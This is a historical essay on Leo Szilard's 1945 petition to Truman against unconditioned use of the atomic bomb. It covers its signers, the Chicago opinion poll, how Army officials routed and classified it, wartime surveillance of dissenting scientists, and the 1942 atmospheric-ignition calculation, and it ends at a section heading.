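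The milder request, taken literally, might not have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima. On July 26 the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which publicly set out terms and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" if Japan refused. Japan's prime minister told journalists that his government could only ignore it. Truman could then have read the July 17 petition and decided that he had met its main condition. Szilard could have replied that the terms were not "in detail", since they left out the question that mattered most in Tokyo, whether the emperor would keep his throne. Truman's advisers had removed a promise about the emperor from the Declaration's draft. But the petition did not mention the emperor either, only assuring the Japanese a life of peaceful pursuits in their homeland, and the Declaration offered disarmed soldiers something similar.

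The petition also did not ask for a demonstration or for a warning that the United States had a new weapon. People often attribute both requests to Szilard, probably because they confuse the petition with the Franck Report or the texts from Oak Ridge.

### Three texts from Oak Ridge

The physicist Eugene Wigner carried Szilard's petition to the Clinton Laboratories, the research site at Oak Ridge. Scientists there wrote three responses, two broadly supporting it and one opposing it.

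The eighteen signers who amended the last paragraph asked for more than Szilard did. They asked Truman to allow the use of atomic bombs, particularly against cities, only if Japan had been given a chance to surrender on terms that let it develop peacefully, Japan had been convincingly warned that refusal would bring a new weapon, and the United States shared with its allies the responsibility for using the bomb. The Potsdam Declaration did not meet the second condition because it did not mention a new weapon.

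At least 67 others signed a longer statement. Howard Gest, who signed it as a young chemist, found it in the National Archives decades later and printed it in full in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* (Gest, 2001). The signers wanted the United States to describe and demonstrate the weapon, then give Japan time to consider the consequences of further refusal, before using it "without restriction". They also wanted it demonstrated to the peoples of the world whatever happened in the war with Japan, because they hoped world opinion would then help keep the peace. Their proposal was close to the Franck Report's and did not mention surrender terms.

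Two Clinton Laboratories scientists, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote the opposing text. They asked whether the country should go on "shedding American blood" when it had the means to a quick victory, and they wanted the bomb used at once if it would save even a handful of American lives. They thought moral arguments had no place in something as immoral as war. They also complained that Szilard's petition had endangered the project's security merely by passing through the plant. In a separate letter to Compton, Parker added that the weapon would help tame Russia. Kirstein describes this as one of the earliest written arguments for using the bomb as a diplomatic tool.

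The Army agreed with Parker and Ballantine about security. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), military authorities stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge because it implied that the project had a usable bomb. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it.

### How many people signed?

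Counts of the petition's signatures range from "about sixty" to 155. Most of the confusion comes from the way Szilard collected them, with groups at the Met Lab signing nine separate copies that each had between two and fourteen names. One of these copies, transcribed in DocsTeach's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), has twelve names, including Szilard's and Wigner's.

Szilard put the number of signers at 67 at least four times in 1945, and a mailing receipt he kept with his copy of the petition lists the senders as "67 scientists". The editors of his recollections found 68 names on the original, which he got back in 1957, and the National Security Archive says "about 68". The Army's composite list in the National Archives has 70. It is the best count for Chicago because it gives names and jobs.

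The totals for both sites fit together once it is clear what each writer added up:

- Gest adds Szilard's 67, the 67 on the longer Oak Ridge statement and the eighteen who amended the last paragraph. This makes 152.
- The historians Kai Bird and Lawrence Lifschultz give 155, which is what the same sum comes to with seventy for Chicago. Their mistake was to put all 155 on Szilard's petition.
- Kirstein counts seventy in Chicago and 87 at Oak Ridge, or 157. His Oak Ridge figure appears to include Parker and Ballantine, who wanted to use the bomb.

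About 155 people therefore signed one of the three texts that asked for limits on the bomb's use, and at least six more had signed only the July 3 version. Szilard's seventy signers made up a little under a third of the Met Lab's scientific staff, if that staff numbered between 225 and 250. In a letter he hoped to publish that August, Szilard called the signers "at least a substantial minority", which seems fair.

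### From Szilard to the file

Szilard did not want to use the official channel. He had tried to reach Roosevelt that spring with an introduction from Einstein, but Roosevelt died first, and James Byrnes refused to pass a memorandum of his on to Truman. This time his colleagues pressed him to go through Compton, and he reluctantly agreed. The papers then took thirteen days to travel from Chicago to the Secretary of War's office:

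- **July 19.** Szilard gave Compton six unsigned copies and a signed one in a sealed envelope. He asked that only someone authorized to open the President's mail should open the envelope, because he wanted to keep the names from the Army.
- **July 24.** Compton sent the papers to Colonel Nichols, with a memorandum saying that Szilard had failed to get signatures for a request not to use the bomb at all. He probably included the July 3 version too, without Szilard's knowledge.
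- **July 25.** Nichols sent ten petitions and letters from Chicago and Oak Ridge to General Groves by military police courier.
- **August 1.** Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's office, where Stimson's assistant George Harrison put them in a secret file.

Truman never saw the papers, and Gest found no record that Stimson ever commented on them. Gest examined the brown envelope, which is still in the archive, and found that it was roughly torn open and had no marks showing that the White House had received it.

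The petition followed the normal chain of command from a laboratory to the Secretary of War, although Gest writes that Groves devised this "circuitous route" to keep it from Truman. Groves's delay looks more suspicious. He kept the papers for a week, more than half of the whole journey, while the time for changing anyone's mind was running out. He had just drafted the order to drop the bombs. The Army's acting chief of staff signed it in Washington on July 25, the day Nichols sent the petitions on, after Stimson had approved the text from Potsdam. Even with prompt delivery, Truman would have had to reverse an order to grant the petition, though he would have had twelve days to do it.

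Accounts differ on whether Stimson could have read the petition on August 1. The museum and Gest's main narrative both put him in Europe with Truman that day. But Gest also notes that Stimson got back on July 30, and Kirstein agrees that he had returned. If so, the petition stopped a few yards from the only man in Washington who regularly discussed the bomb with the President.

In his covering letter to Groves, Nichols recommended sending the papers to the President "with the proper comments", which suggests that the Army did not only want to bury the petition. He thought that forwarding them would make it easier to "control the individual activities of the various scientists" who had ideas about the weapon's political and social implications, and would keep those scientists in the proper channels. This reason had little to do with their arguments. People who believed that the channel worked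 would have less reason to go around it. His reasoning was sensible, and he saw nothing in it to hide, since he quoted the passage in his 1987 memoirs. His superiors did not take the advice, so although the scientists had used the proper channel, the President got neither their papers nor Nichols's comments.

Nichols also assured Groves that the papers, taken together, "generally support the present plans for use of the weapon", and cited a poll as evidence.

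### The Chicago poll

Compton had asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Met Lab, to find out what its scientists thought about using the bomb. According to *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945), he took the questions by hand to eight section chiefs, who showed them individually to some of the people in their groups. Each person put the number of his or her preferred option into an envelope. About two-thirds of the academic staff voted, not counting the Argonne Laboratory and the patent division, which Daniels did not poll.

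Daniels dated the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but July 18 was a Wednesday. The vote was more likely on Thursday, July 12, since Ptak (2008), a bookseller who writes about the history of science, places it before the bomb test of July 16. If so, the voters did not yet know whether the plutonium bomb would work.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at minimum cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
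| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |
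| Total | 150 | 100% |

The same 150 ballots can support four quite different headlines:

- **61 percent for military use.** Options 1 and 2 together have 23 + 69 = 92 votes.
- **72 percent for a demonstration followed by a new chance to surrender.** Options 2 and 3 have 69 + 39 = 108 votes.
- **85 percent against immediate full use.** Every option except the first adds up to 69 + 39 + 16 + 3 = 127 votes.
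- **87 percent for using the bomb if all else failed.** Options 1, 2 and 3 have 23 + 69 + 39 = 131 votes.

In his letter of July 1945, Nichols quoted the shares for options 1 and 2 separately. In his memoirs he added them and wrote that 61 percent favored using the bomb against Japan "in a military setting". *U.S. News & World Report* used the 72 percent figure in 1960, when it published interviews with Szilard and others, and Gest considers 72 percent the correct reading. The other two figures are simple sums from Daniels's table.

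The 61 percent and the 72 percent add up to more than 100 because both include the 69 people who chose a military demonstration in Japan. The phrase could mean exploding a bomb over an empty stretch of Japan in view of the army, or hitting a naval base with few civilians nearby. Kirstein notes that officials also used it as a euphemism for bombing a city. Depending on whether a reader stresses "military" or "demonstration", these voters can be counted as supporters of an attack or with those who wanted to show Japan the bomb first. Daniels's table does not show which meaning the voters had in mind.

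Whatever they meant by a demonstration, the voters for option 2 clearly wanted a pause after it, so that Japan could surrender before "full use". The order of July 25 provided for no pause and told the Air Force to drop additional bombs on the listed targets as soon as the project staff had them ready. The Interim Committee had recommended striking a war plant surrounded by workers' houses, without warning. Only option 1 clearly fits those plans, and 15 percent chose it. Nichols could fairly have told Groves that most of the voters accepted some military action against Japan, but not that they supported the present plans.

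The figures also weaken the view that the Met Lab was firmly against the bomb. Only nineteen people voted for options 4 and 5, which ruled out using it in the war, although Szilard had started collecting signatures more than a week before. Unless most of the seventy signers did not vote, many of them must have been willing to see the bomb used eventually. This fits Kirstein's reading of the petition as conditional. The ballot did not include Szilard's proposal to publish the surrender terms first, so nobody knows how many would have chosen it.

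### Arneson's reasons

The fullest official explanation of why the papers went no further dates from May 24, 1946, ten months afterward. Captain Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, wrote a memorandum for the War Department's files. It gives three reasons for the decision that sending the petition to the White House would serve "no useful purpose":

1. The proper authorities had already fully considered and settled the use of the bomb.
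2. The scientists had had "adequate opportunity" to express their views to the Interim Committee through its Scientific Panel.
3. The President was out of the country.

Arneson did not name the person who made this decision. He also described the petition as a request "that the bomb not be used in the present war", which leaves out its main condition. Compton's and Harrison's summaries of the Franck Report had the same fault. Gest calls Arneson's version a "blatant distortion". Arneson may only have been careless, but his version made the petition look easy for a government at war to dismiss.

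In the spring of 1946, A. J. Muste, head of the pacifist Fellowship of Reconciliation, was asking about the petition. A general at the War Department answered him a week after Arneson wrote the memorandum. Whole passages of the memorandum also appear in talking points that the Secretary of War could use with Truman's press secretary. Arneson was probably preparing the Department for questions, so the memorandum is better evidence of how the Department defended the decision than of how anyone reached it.

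The third reason is weak because the Army had no trouble getting important papers to Potsdam. Groves finished his long report on the bomb test on July 18, and Truman had heard its contents by July 21. The Army sent the text of the bombing order to Potsdam and received approval within about a day. A one-page petition could have traveled the same way, and Truman was going to be home on August 7 anyway.

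The first reason is largely true. The Interim Committee had twice recommended using the bomb, and the order existed by the end of July. But the signers had addressed the one person who could still change his mind, and officials having settled the matter is a poor reason not to tell him that some of the people who built the weapon objected.

Arneson's claim that the scientists had adequate opportunity to express their views has some support. The Scientific Panel was free to take those views to the Interim Committee, and by the end of June both the panel and Harrison had told Stimson that some scientists objected. Few weapons programs have given their staff even that much opportunity to be heard. An official might reasonably have felt that the petition only repeated an objection he had already heard.

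But the opportunity came too late and was too narrow. Compton told the laboratory about it only after the Interim Committee had made its first recommendation. By July the panel's four members had endorsed direct military use, so a dissenter would have been asking opponents to speak for him. They had also disclaimed any special competence in the political and military questions he was raising.

Some scientists had asked for better representation. On June 6 fifteen of them, including Gest's group leader Charles Coryell, signed a letter proposing that the chemist Harold Urey join the panel. Nineteen people at the Met Lab, including Franck and Szilard, signed a similar letter to Stimson on June 11. Both groups praised the panel's four physicists and argued for adding Urey because of his expertise in separating isotopes, so the letters were not protests about the bomb. The panel still had only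 its four original members when it reported on June 16.

The Army stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge. Many workers on the project did not know that they were making a bomb, so they could hardly have used a channel for giving opinions about it.

### Why did the petition stay secret?

Szilard tried to publish the petition as soon as the bomb became public. On August 6, the day of the Hiroshima bombing, he asked the Army's office in Chicago whether it objected to releasing the text. He had no written reply by August 11, so he announced that he would feel free to release it after 5:30 p.m. on August 13 unless an officer showed him in writing that it contained a military secret. He promised to withhold the signers' names and offered to clear the matter with the White House. He later said that the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, agreed to declassify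 the petition.

Szilard then offered the text to the journal *Science* for publication around August 25. That day, a Saturday, he telegraphed the editors that he could not release it. He told Robert Hutchins, the university's chancellor, that the Manhattan District had telephoned him on a Saturday and warned that publishing anything on the bomb without its approval might break his employment contract. That call was probably why he withdrew the text. Groves wanted the petition classified as secret again. Szilard asked for the reason in writing, since the text contained no technical information, and an officer sent him a three-page letter stamped "Secret".

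Two explanations survive from this exchange. As Szilard remembered the letter, the officer said he could not know what was in Groves's mind, but assumed that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project that could have slowed the work. In a letter to Hutchins written within days of the ruling, Szilard gave the rule the Army relied on. The Manhattan District's definition of "secret" included information that might be "injurious to the prestige of any governmental activity". Szilard pointed out that Congress had used a very different definition in the Espionage Act.

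Both explanations concern the Army's reputation, not the risk of helping an enemy. Szilard found it ironic that in the same month the government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had made the bomb. He had argued against releasing it because it gave away too much. Nichols, meanwhile, had written to him that the end of the fighting changed nothing and that "loose talk and speculation" about the project "must be controlled".

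Szilard told Hutchins that scientists should restrain themselves voluntarily while the government tried to negotiate international control, but that he would not submit to coercion. He did not publish the petition. When the War Department answered Muste in 1946, it seemed to let the signers decide whether to publish. Muste urged the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to act on that answer, but the petition stayed classified for another decade.

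Sources give different years for the petition's release because officials cleared different copies at different times. The Atomic Energy Commission canceled the classification of Szilard's own copy on July 23, 1957. Gest dates the declassification to September 1958, which matches a Defense Department directive of September 27, 1958. A stamp on the July 4 cover letter in the National Archives cites that directive. The stamp also bears the date November 3, 1961, apparently when someone applied the directive to that sheet. In August 1963 a New Zealand newspaper still ran the story of Szilard and Groves under the headline *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*.

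## What did dissent cost, and why did so few scientists join it?

Almost three years before the petition, General Groves considered having Leo Szilard locked up. On October 28, 1942, six weeks after taking charge of the project, he drafted a letter to the Attorney General in the name of the Secretary of War. It called Szilard an "enemy alien" and asked that he be interned until the war ended. *The plot against Leo Szilard* (Wellerstein, 2015) explains that Compton had tried to move Szilard out of the Chicago laboratory and feared Szilard might quit. Compton and Szilard reached an agreement, and Groves never sent the letter.

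In 1942 Szilard was complaining about how the project was run, not objecting to the use of the bomb, so the draft can't count as punishment for moral dissent. But it did not accuse him of any offense either. Groves was ready to have a scientist held without charge because of what he might do or say once he left. Wellerstein knows of nobody whom Groves interned this way, though Groves considered it at least once more, for Hans Halban, a physicist who had come from France.

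### Groves's file on Szilard

Army agents followed Szilard at various times during the war, including on a trip to Washington in June 1943. That month Groves ordered them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results", because one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information. On that reasoning, innocent behavior could never have ended the investigation. Gene Dannen, who publishes documents on Szilard and the bomb, writes in a comment on Wellerstein's article that agents also searched Szilard's rooms without warrants and monitored his mail and telephone.

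In a memorandum of June 1, 1945, Groves called Szilard untrustworthy and uncooperative. Groves claimed to have kept him on "at a large salary solely for security reasons", meaning that Szilard was less dangerous inside the project than outside it. Vannevar Bush had followed the same policy before Groves arrived. The Navy would not clear Arthur Compton because he had signed too many questionable petitions. In February 1942, Bush told Navy security officers that it was often better to employ a doubtful man than to leave him without any control.

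Dannen disputes that Groves kept Szilard on deliberately. He says Groves made Szilard choose between giving up his patent rights and leaving the project, and that Szilard stayed because leaving felt like deserting a post in wartime. William Lanouette, Szilard's biographer, adds that Groves took Szilard off the payroll during the negotiations. If Dannen and Lanouette are right, Groves was at one point willing to lose Szilard, and the explanation he gave in 1945 was at least partly hindsight.

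Groves looked for evidence against Szilard again while the petition was circulating. On July 4, 1945, he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, who had employed Szilard at Oxford before the war. Groves asked what Cherwell and Szilard had discussed when they met in Washington in May 1943. He said he was collecting all the facts about Szilard "to prevent any unjustified action". Dannen (1995), in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, thinks Groves wanted grounds for a charge under the Espionage Act. Groves mentions neither the Act nor the petition in his letter, but Wellerstein also finds signs in the files that he was trying to build an espionage case. His sudden interest in a two-year-old conversation also seems unlikely to have been routine, since he wrote the same week Szilard was collecting signatures.

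Cherwell's answer of July 12 gave Groves nothing to use against Szilard. Cherwell recalled that Szilard had complained about compartmentalization but had refused to discuss even a technical point from their own work at Oxford, because he now worked for the American government. Cherwell called his security "good to the point of brusqueness". Szilard had mostly wanted to talk about how to prevent an arms race, a worry he had already raised at Oxford before the war. Groves later denied that Szilard had any real moral concerns, though his own files contained evidence of them.

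### "Undesirable scientists"

On May 31, 1945, the day before it recommended using the bomb, the Interim Committee discussed what the meeting notes in Burr's collection call "undesirable scientists". Groves said that people of doubtful discretion and uncertain loyalty had plagued the project from the beginning. The committee agreed that the project could not dismiss them until the Army had used the bomb, or at least tested it, and should get rid of them after that.

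This was eleven days before Franck's committee finished its report and more than a month before the petition, so the item was not a response to either. It shows that officials planned to remove certain people as soon as the project could spare them. The four physicists of the Scientific Panel attended the meeting as guests and heard Groves describe some of their colleagues as a loyalty problem. The scientists in Chicago would soon learn that this panel was their route to the committee.

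Two lists of the petition's signers survive in the same archive file as the petition. In a source note to *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Dannen reports that both lists are undated, but that internal evidence dates one to late 1945 and the other to late 1946. They give the signers' jobs, mark each person "Important" or "Not Important", and record when many of them left the project. Dannen thinks it reasonable to conclude that officials made the lists for administrative retaliation.

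The lists show that someone in the government was still keeping track of the signers more than a year after Hiroshima. Retaliation is one possible reason, but a list from late 1946 would include many leaving dates anyway, because the wartime laboratories were shrinking and people were going back to universities. An official could have used the labels to see whose departure would hurt the work, or whose names would carry weight if the petition became public. Evidence that signers lost their jobs sooner than colleagues who had not signed would strengthen the case for retaliation, but Dannen offers no such comparison. The best evidence of a lost job is Lanouette's account that Groves worked behind the scenes to make sure Szilard's contract for atomic research was not renewed in the spring of 1946.

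Groves also tried to pass his suspicions on to his successors. On November 14, 1946, shortly before the Army handed the project to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, he wrote to its chairman, David Lilienthal, in a letter printed in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012). Groves explained that he had cleared some people despite "considerable doubt as to their character, associations, and absolute loyalty", usually because he needed their knowledge. He saw no reason why the Commission could not now remove them.

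Lilienthal replied that Groves had kept these people on long after the war, so he apparently had not thought them a critical danger. Groves answered that removing people was slow. Wellerstein thinks each official was trying to make sure the other would be blamed if one of these employees turned out to be a spy. Groves denied this in 1954 and testified that he had put the matter in writing to force Lilienthal to act. Groves named nobody in the letter and did not mention dissent. Wellerstein guesses that he meant Szilard and people such as Oppenheimer's brother Frank. If so, Groves grouped Szilard, who had offended him mainly by arguing with him, with people he suspected of Communist ties.

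### Groves's side

Groves had good reason to worry. The country was at war, Soviet agents had infiltrated the project, and Szilard openly scorned the Army's rules. Szilard told many people that he feared a military dictatorship, and he repeatedly tried to bypass his superiors and reach the President. By his own account, he also listened when men from other sites told him secrets.

Civilians found Szilard difficult too. When Groves took over, Conant warned him that Szilard had resented being managed by Bush and Conant, who were not nuclear physicists, and would resent a general even more. Groves, who called Szilard "a distinct menace to our success", badly wanted to keep the physicist Eugene Wigner happy because he thought Wigner's work in Chicago was invaluable. He told Voices of the Manhattan Project that Wigner would come back from the Army's goodwill lunches in a better mood, but Szilard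 would then drop into his office and within ten minutes Wigner would be as unhappy as before.

A manager with a deadline could reasonably have wanted Szilard out of the laboratory because he was bad for morale. But Groves treated him as a possible spy, though the two problems call for different remedies. Years of surveillance turned up nothing on Szilard, while the project's security officers missed Klaus Fuchs, who was passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

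### Wilson's meeting at Los Alamos

Months before the petition existed, some people at Los Alamos debated whether to continue work on the bomb. Robert Wilson, a physicist in his early thirties who had been a pacifist before the war, headed the laboratory's research division. He described the debate in a 1982 interview (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*). He put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" (the bomb). Oppenheimer called him in and warned that Army intelligence officers would make trouble for him. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come.

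About twenty people met in the building that housed the cyclotron, a particle accelerator. Wilson thought the meeting took place between January and April 1945. They asked why they were still building a bomb when the war against Germany was nearly won.

Oppenheimer came and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that delegates from many countries would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and that if they didn't know about the bomb, they would be planning the peace without the most important fact about the next war. The scientists distrusted the military and suspected that it would keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone demonstrated it dramatically. They agreed that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it.

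This was a serious argument for finishing the bomb and telling the world about it, but not for dropping one on a city without warning. It also stopped applying once the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on June 26, three weeks before the first test. By then the scientists at Los Alamos had lost two reasons for building the bomb, the race with Germany and the San Francisco conference, but the work went on. Wilson himself called their conclusion a "rationalization".

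Los Alamos stayed quiet even though it was not isolated from Chicago. Wilson traveled to Chicago about once a month as a courier, and he told people at each site what those at the other were saying about a demonstration. He did not know, however, that anyone in Chicago had made a formal proposal to the government.

### Teller's reply to Szilard

When Szilard asked Edward Teller to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, Teller was inclined to sign it but wanted Oppenheimer's opinion first. Teller (1983) recalled in *Seven Hours of Reminiscences* that Oppenheimer made some unflattering remarks about the Chicago scientists, especially Szilard, and then told him that scientists had no right to use their prestige to influence political decisions. Oppenheimer said the leaders in Washington were wise and understood the psychology of the Japanese. Teller was relieved that he did not have to do anything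 about such a difficult question.

Years later Teller learned that, shortly before their conversation, Oppenheimer had given political advice in favor of using the bomb at once. Teller thought this was unfair to Szilard, and it is hard to disagree. Oppenheimer could have answered that Stimson had asked for his opinion and nobody had asked for Szilard's. But that defense assumes scientists should give political advice only when officials ask for it, and Oppenheimer had told Teller something different.

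In his surviving letter to Szilard, Teller wrote that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls" and that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He did not mention wise leaders. He did not believe that any agreement could outlaw any one weapon. He thought the only hope was to abolish war, and that for this the public had to know what the new weapons could do. He added that "for this purpose actual combat use might even be the best thing".

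Teller's letter is dated July 2, a day before the earlier version of the petition, and it opens by referring to a discussion, not a document. Yet in 1983 Teller maintained that he had written it several days after the petition reached him. He may instead have been responding to a conversation with Szilard in Chicago, in which case he had already decided not to protest when the petition arrived. He sent the letter through Oppenheimer, with a note saying he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views, at least on the main points. So he cared about Oppenheimer's approval, whatever the order of events.

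Teller came to regret letting himself be persuaded so easily. He gave three reasons why he had been: as an immigrant he was very aware of how little he knew about politics, he had not taken time to think through the consequences, and he wanted to stay friends with Oppenheimer. "I failed my first test", he wrote. Teller had testified against Oppenheimer in 1954, so he had a motive for giving Oppenheimer a large share of the blame. But the reasons he gave about himself are unflattering, which makes them easier to believe.

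### Rotblat's exit

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left because the bomb was supposed to deter Hitler from using one of his own. In October 1944 the head of the team, James Chadwick, told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat then asked to go home.

Chadwick took the request to the laboratory's intelligence chief, Captain Peer de Silva, who showed him a thick file on Rotblat. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, Rotblat said that agents had followed him for months. They believed he planned to return to England and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The file drew on his meetings with a young woman in Santa Fe. He said he was helping her through a difficult time. Chadwick had permitted the visits, but they broke a security regulation. The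 agents had recorded dates and places, but Rotblat could show that he had been elsewhere, and de Silva conceded that the file was worthless.

De Silva still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. A 2005 article in The New York Review of Books, whose author had exchanged e-mails with Rotblat, reported that security officials had threatened to arrest him if he did. As a cover story, Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland, which was also true. His colleagues gave him a farewell party. A box holding all his papers disappeared from a train between Washington and New York before he sailed on Christmas Eve.

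According to Wellerstein, Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues that Rotblat was also partly pushed out. Groves was alarmed that French scientists from the project wanted to go home and see their old chief, a Communist, and Chadwick could make his own position easier by removing anyone who was not British. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. When he first published his account in 1985, he admitted that he had left out personal matters of some importance. Brown may well be right about Chadwick's interests, but they only explain why Rotblat found it fairly easy to leave, not why he wanted to.

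The condition that Rotblat keep quiet about his reasons for leaving mattered more than the false accusation. Other people at Los Alamos had joined because of Germany. If Rotblat had been free to explain, they would have learned that there was no German bomb and that a colleague thought this a good enough reason to stop, but they heard that he missed his wife.

### Why Chicago?

The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* traces most of the concern about the bomb to the Met Lab, where small groups were questioning its use by early 1945. Teller attributed this to the free time people there had once their main work was done. Oak Ridge fits his explanation, because the signatures there came from the Clinton Laboratories, which had been the pilot plant for Hanford and had also finished their largest job.

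The people at Los Alamos were still struggling to make the bomb work. Around July 1, as Szilard was preparing his petition, the project finally received reliable detonators for the plutonium bomb. Groves said they cut the chance of the bomb failing because of its detonators from 1 in 300 to 1 in 30,000.

Chicago had other advantages for a dissenter. Compton's briefing of June 2 gave the staff something definite to respond to, and Szilard and Franck were there to organize the response. At least twelve of the seventy people who signed the July 17 petition worked in biology or health, and some of them may have thought more than most physicists about what radiation does to people. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer was the obvious person to organize a debate, but he discouraged it.

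### Why most scientists said nothing

Overwork only partly explains why so few scientists at Los Alamos dissented. Rotblat remembered twenty or twenty-five people, sometimes including Oppenheimer, gathering in the evenings to discuss whether to divide Germany after the war and what to do about the Far East. They had time for politics but mostly avoided the political questions raised by their own work.

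Rotblat asked colleagues, mostly later, why they had stayed. The reason they gave most often, according to his article excerpted in *Rotblat Account*, was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should begin only after the test. Waiting until then left almost no time for debate, because the Army issued the bombing order nine days after the test and destroyed Hiroshima twelve days after that. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves’s Interview Part 3*, Groves said that the scientists also came to feel an "oppressive weight" because the government was betting so much money on their being right. Academic scientists had never been in that position, and it must have been hard to suggest stopping just before the result came in.

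Teller trusted the leaders in Washington and thought scientists were ignorant of politics, so keeping quiet seemed responsible to him. Franck's committee was just as modest about its political knowledge but spoke up anyway. Being an immigrant also made Teller cautious, and he suspected that years under Fascism had made Fermi cautious too. But Franck and Szilard dissented even though they were also refugees.

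Fear was probably a smaller factor than Groves's files suggest. Most of what he did to Szilard was secret, so it could not have frightened other scientists. They did see the censorship of their mail and warnings like the one Oppenheimer gave Wilson. Rotblat met colleagues who thought the project should have stopped but feared for their careers, though he counted them among a minority who had any qualms. In Chicago, twenty-two of the seventy signers were junior chemists or physicists, research assistants, or held similar posts. Two of the signers were soldiers, who had more to fear from the Army than any professor did.

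Many scientists agreed with using the bomb. Some told Rotblat they had accepted that it would save American lives, which Compton and his colleagues presented to Stimson as an obligation. Rotblat thought most of the others were content to let someone else decide. The Chicago poll suggests that agreement with using the bomb was common, but that most of those who agreed wanted a demonstration first. A scientist who said nothing in July 1945 may therefore have been agreeing to a different plan from the Army's.

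Teller did not pass the petition around Los Alamos, so nearly all the scientists there never had the chance to sign it. The lack of signatures is therefore not evidence that they supported the bombing more strongly than their colleagues in Chicago. They may have, as the jubilation Teller saw at Los Alamos after Hiroshima suggests, but nobody polled them.

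## Which warnings did get a hearing?

In the summer of 1942, three years before Szilard's petition, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton in person. Some of the country's best physicists worked on it, and nobody told them it was outside their competence. Compton later handled the Franck Report and the petition too, but neither got the same reception.

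### Teller's question about the air

Teller was in Berkeley that summer with a small group of theorists whom Oppenheimer had gathered to study how a bomb would work. He was already thinking about a much larger weapon, later called the hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make light nuclei join together, a process called fusion. If a bomb could start fusion in a tank of heavy hydrogen, it might also start it in the nitrogen that makes up most of the atmosphere. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that the air was the real worry. The ocean contains some heavy hydrogen, but the nuclei are too far apart to sustain a reaction.

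Oppenheimer took a train to see Compton, who was on vacation at a lake in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the trip to the summer of 1942, while *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (Nautilus) dates it to July 1943. The earlier date fits better because Hans Bethe, a member of the Berkeley group, remembered the trip as part of the same episode.

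Bethe had worked out how fusion heats the stars, so he was the obvious person to check Teller's idea. In a 1991 interview included in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), he said he calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller was soon convinced, Bethe said, and so was Oppenheimer when he got back.

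The fullest early version of the argument is a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, which Los Alamos numbered LA-602. It goes roughly like this:

1. A bomb heats the surrounding air, so the nitrogen nuclei move very fast. They all carry a positive charge and repel one another, but at a high enough temperature some collide hard enough to fuse.
2. The most energetic likely result is a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. The reaction releases up to 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), a unit physicists use for the energy of single particles.
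3. The fragments collide with other nuclei and heat them, which could cause more fusion. Some of the energy also passes to the electrons in the hot gas.
4. The electrons give off x-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these x-rays, so they carry energy out of the hot region.
5. The fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the x-rays remove it.

The report defined a "safety factor" as the ratio of energy lost to energy produced. If the factor is above 1, the fire goes out. The three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as treating nitrogen nuclei as far more reactive than they probably were. Even so, the factor never fell below about 1.6. The abstract, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, calls the drop to this value the only "disquieting feature".

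The factor falls to 1.6 at a temperature of about 10 MeV, or 116 billion degrees Celsius, but no bomb could have made the air that hot. Bethe (1946) estimated in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the existing bombs heated the surrounding air to about a million degrees.

A bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume, because in a small one the fast fragments would escape before they could heat anything. LA-602 considered a ball of air 57 meters in radius, which contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so heating the nuclei alone would take

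4 × 10³¹ × 15 = 6 × 10³² MeV.

Splitting a kilogram of uranium or plutonium completely releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. The bomb would therefore have to split

6 × 10³² ÷ (5 × 10²⁶) = 1.2 million kilograms.

The bomb tested in July 1945 split a little over one kilogram.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also considered hydrogen bombs far larger than any planned. These would heat so much air that the x-rays would hit electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy, a form of the effect for which Compton had won his Nobel Prize.

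### What the physicists knew before the first test

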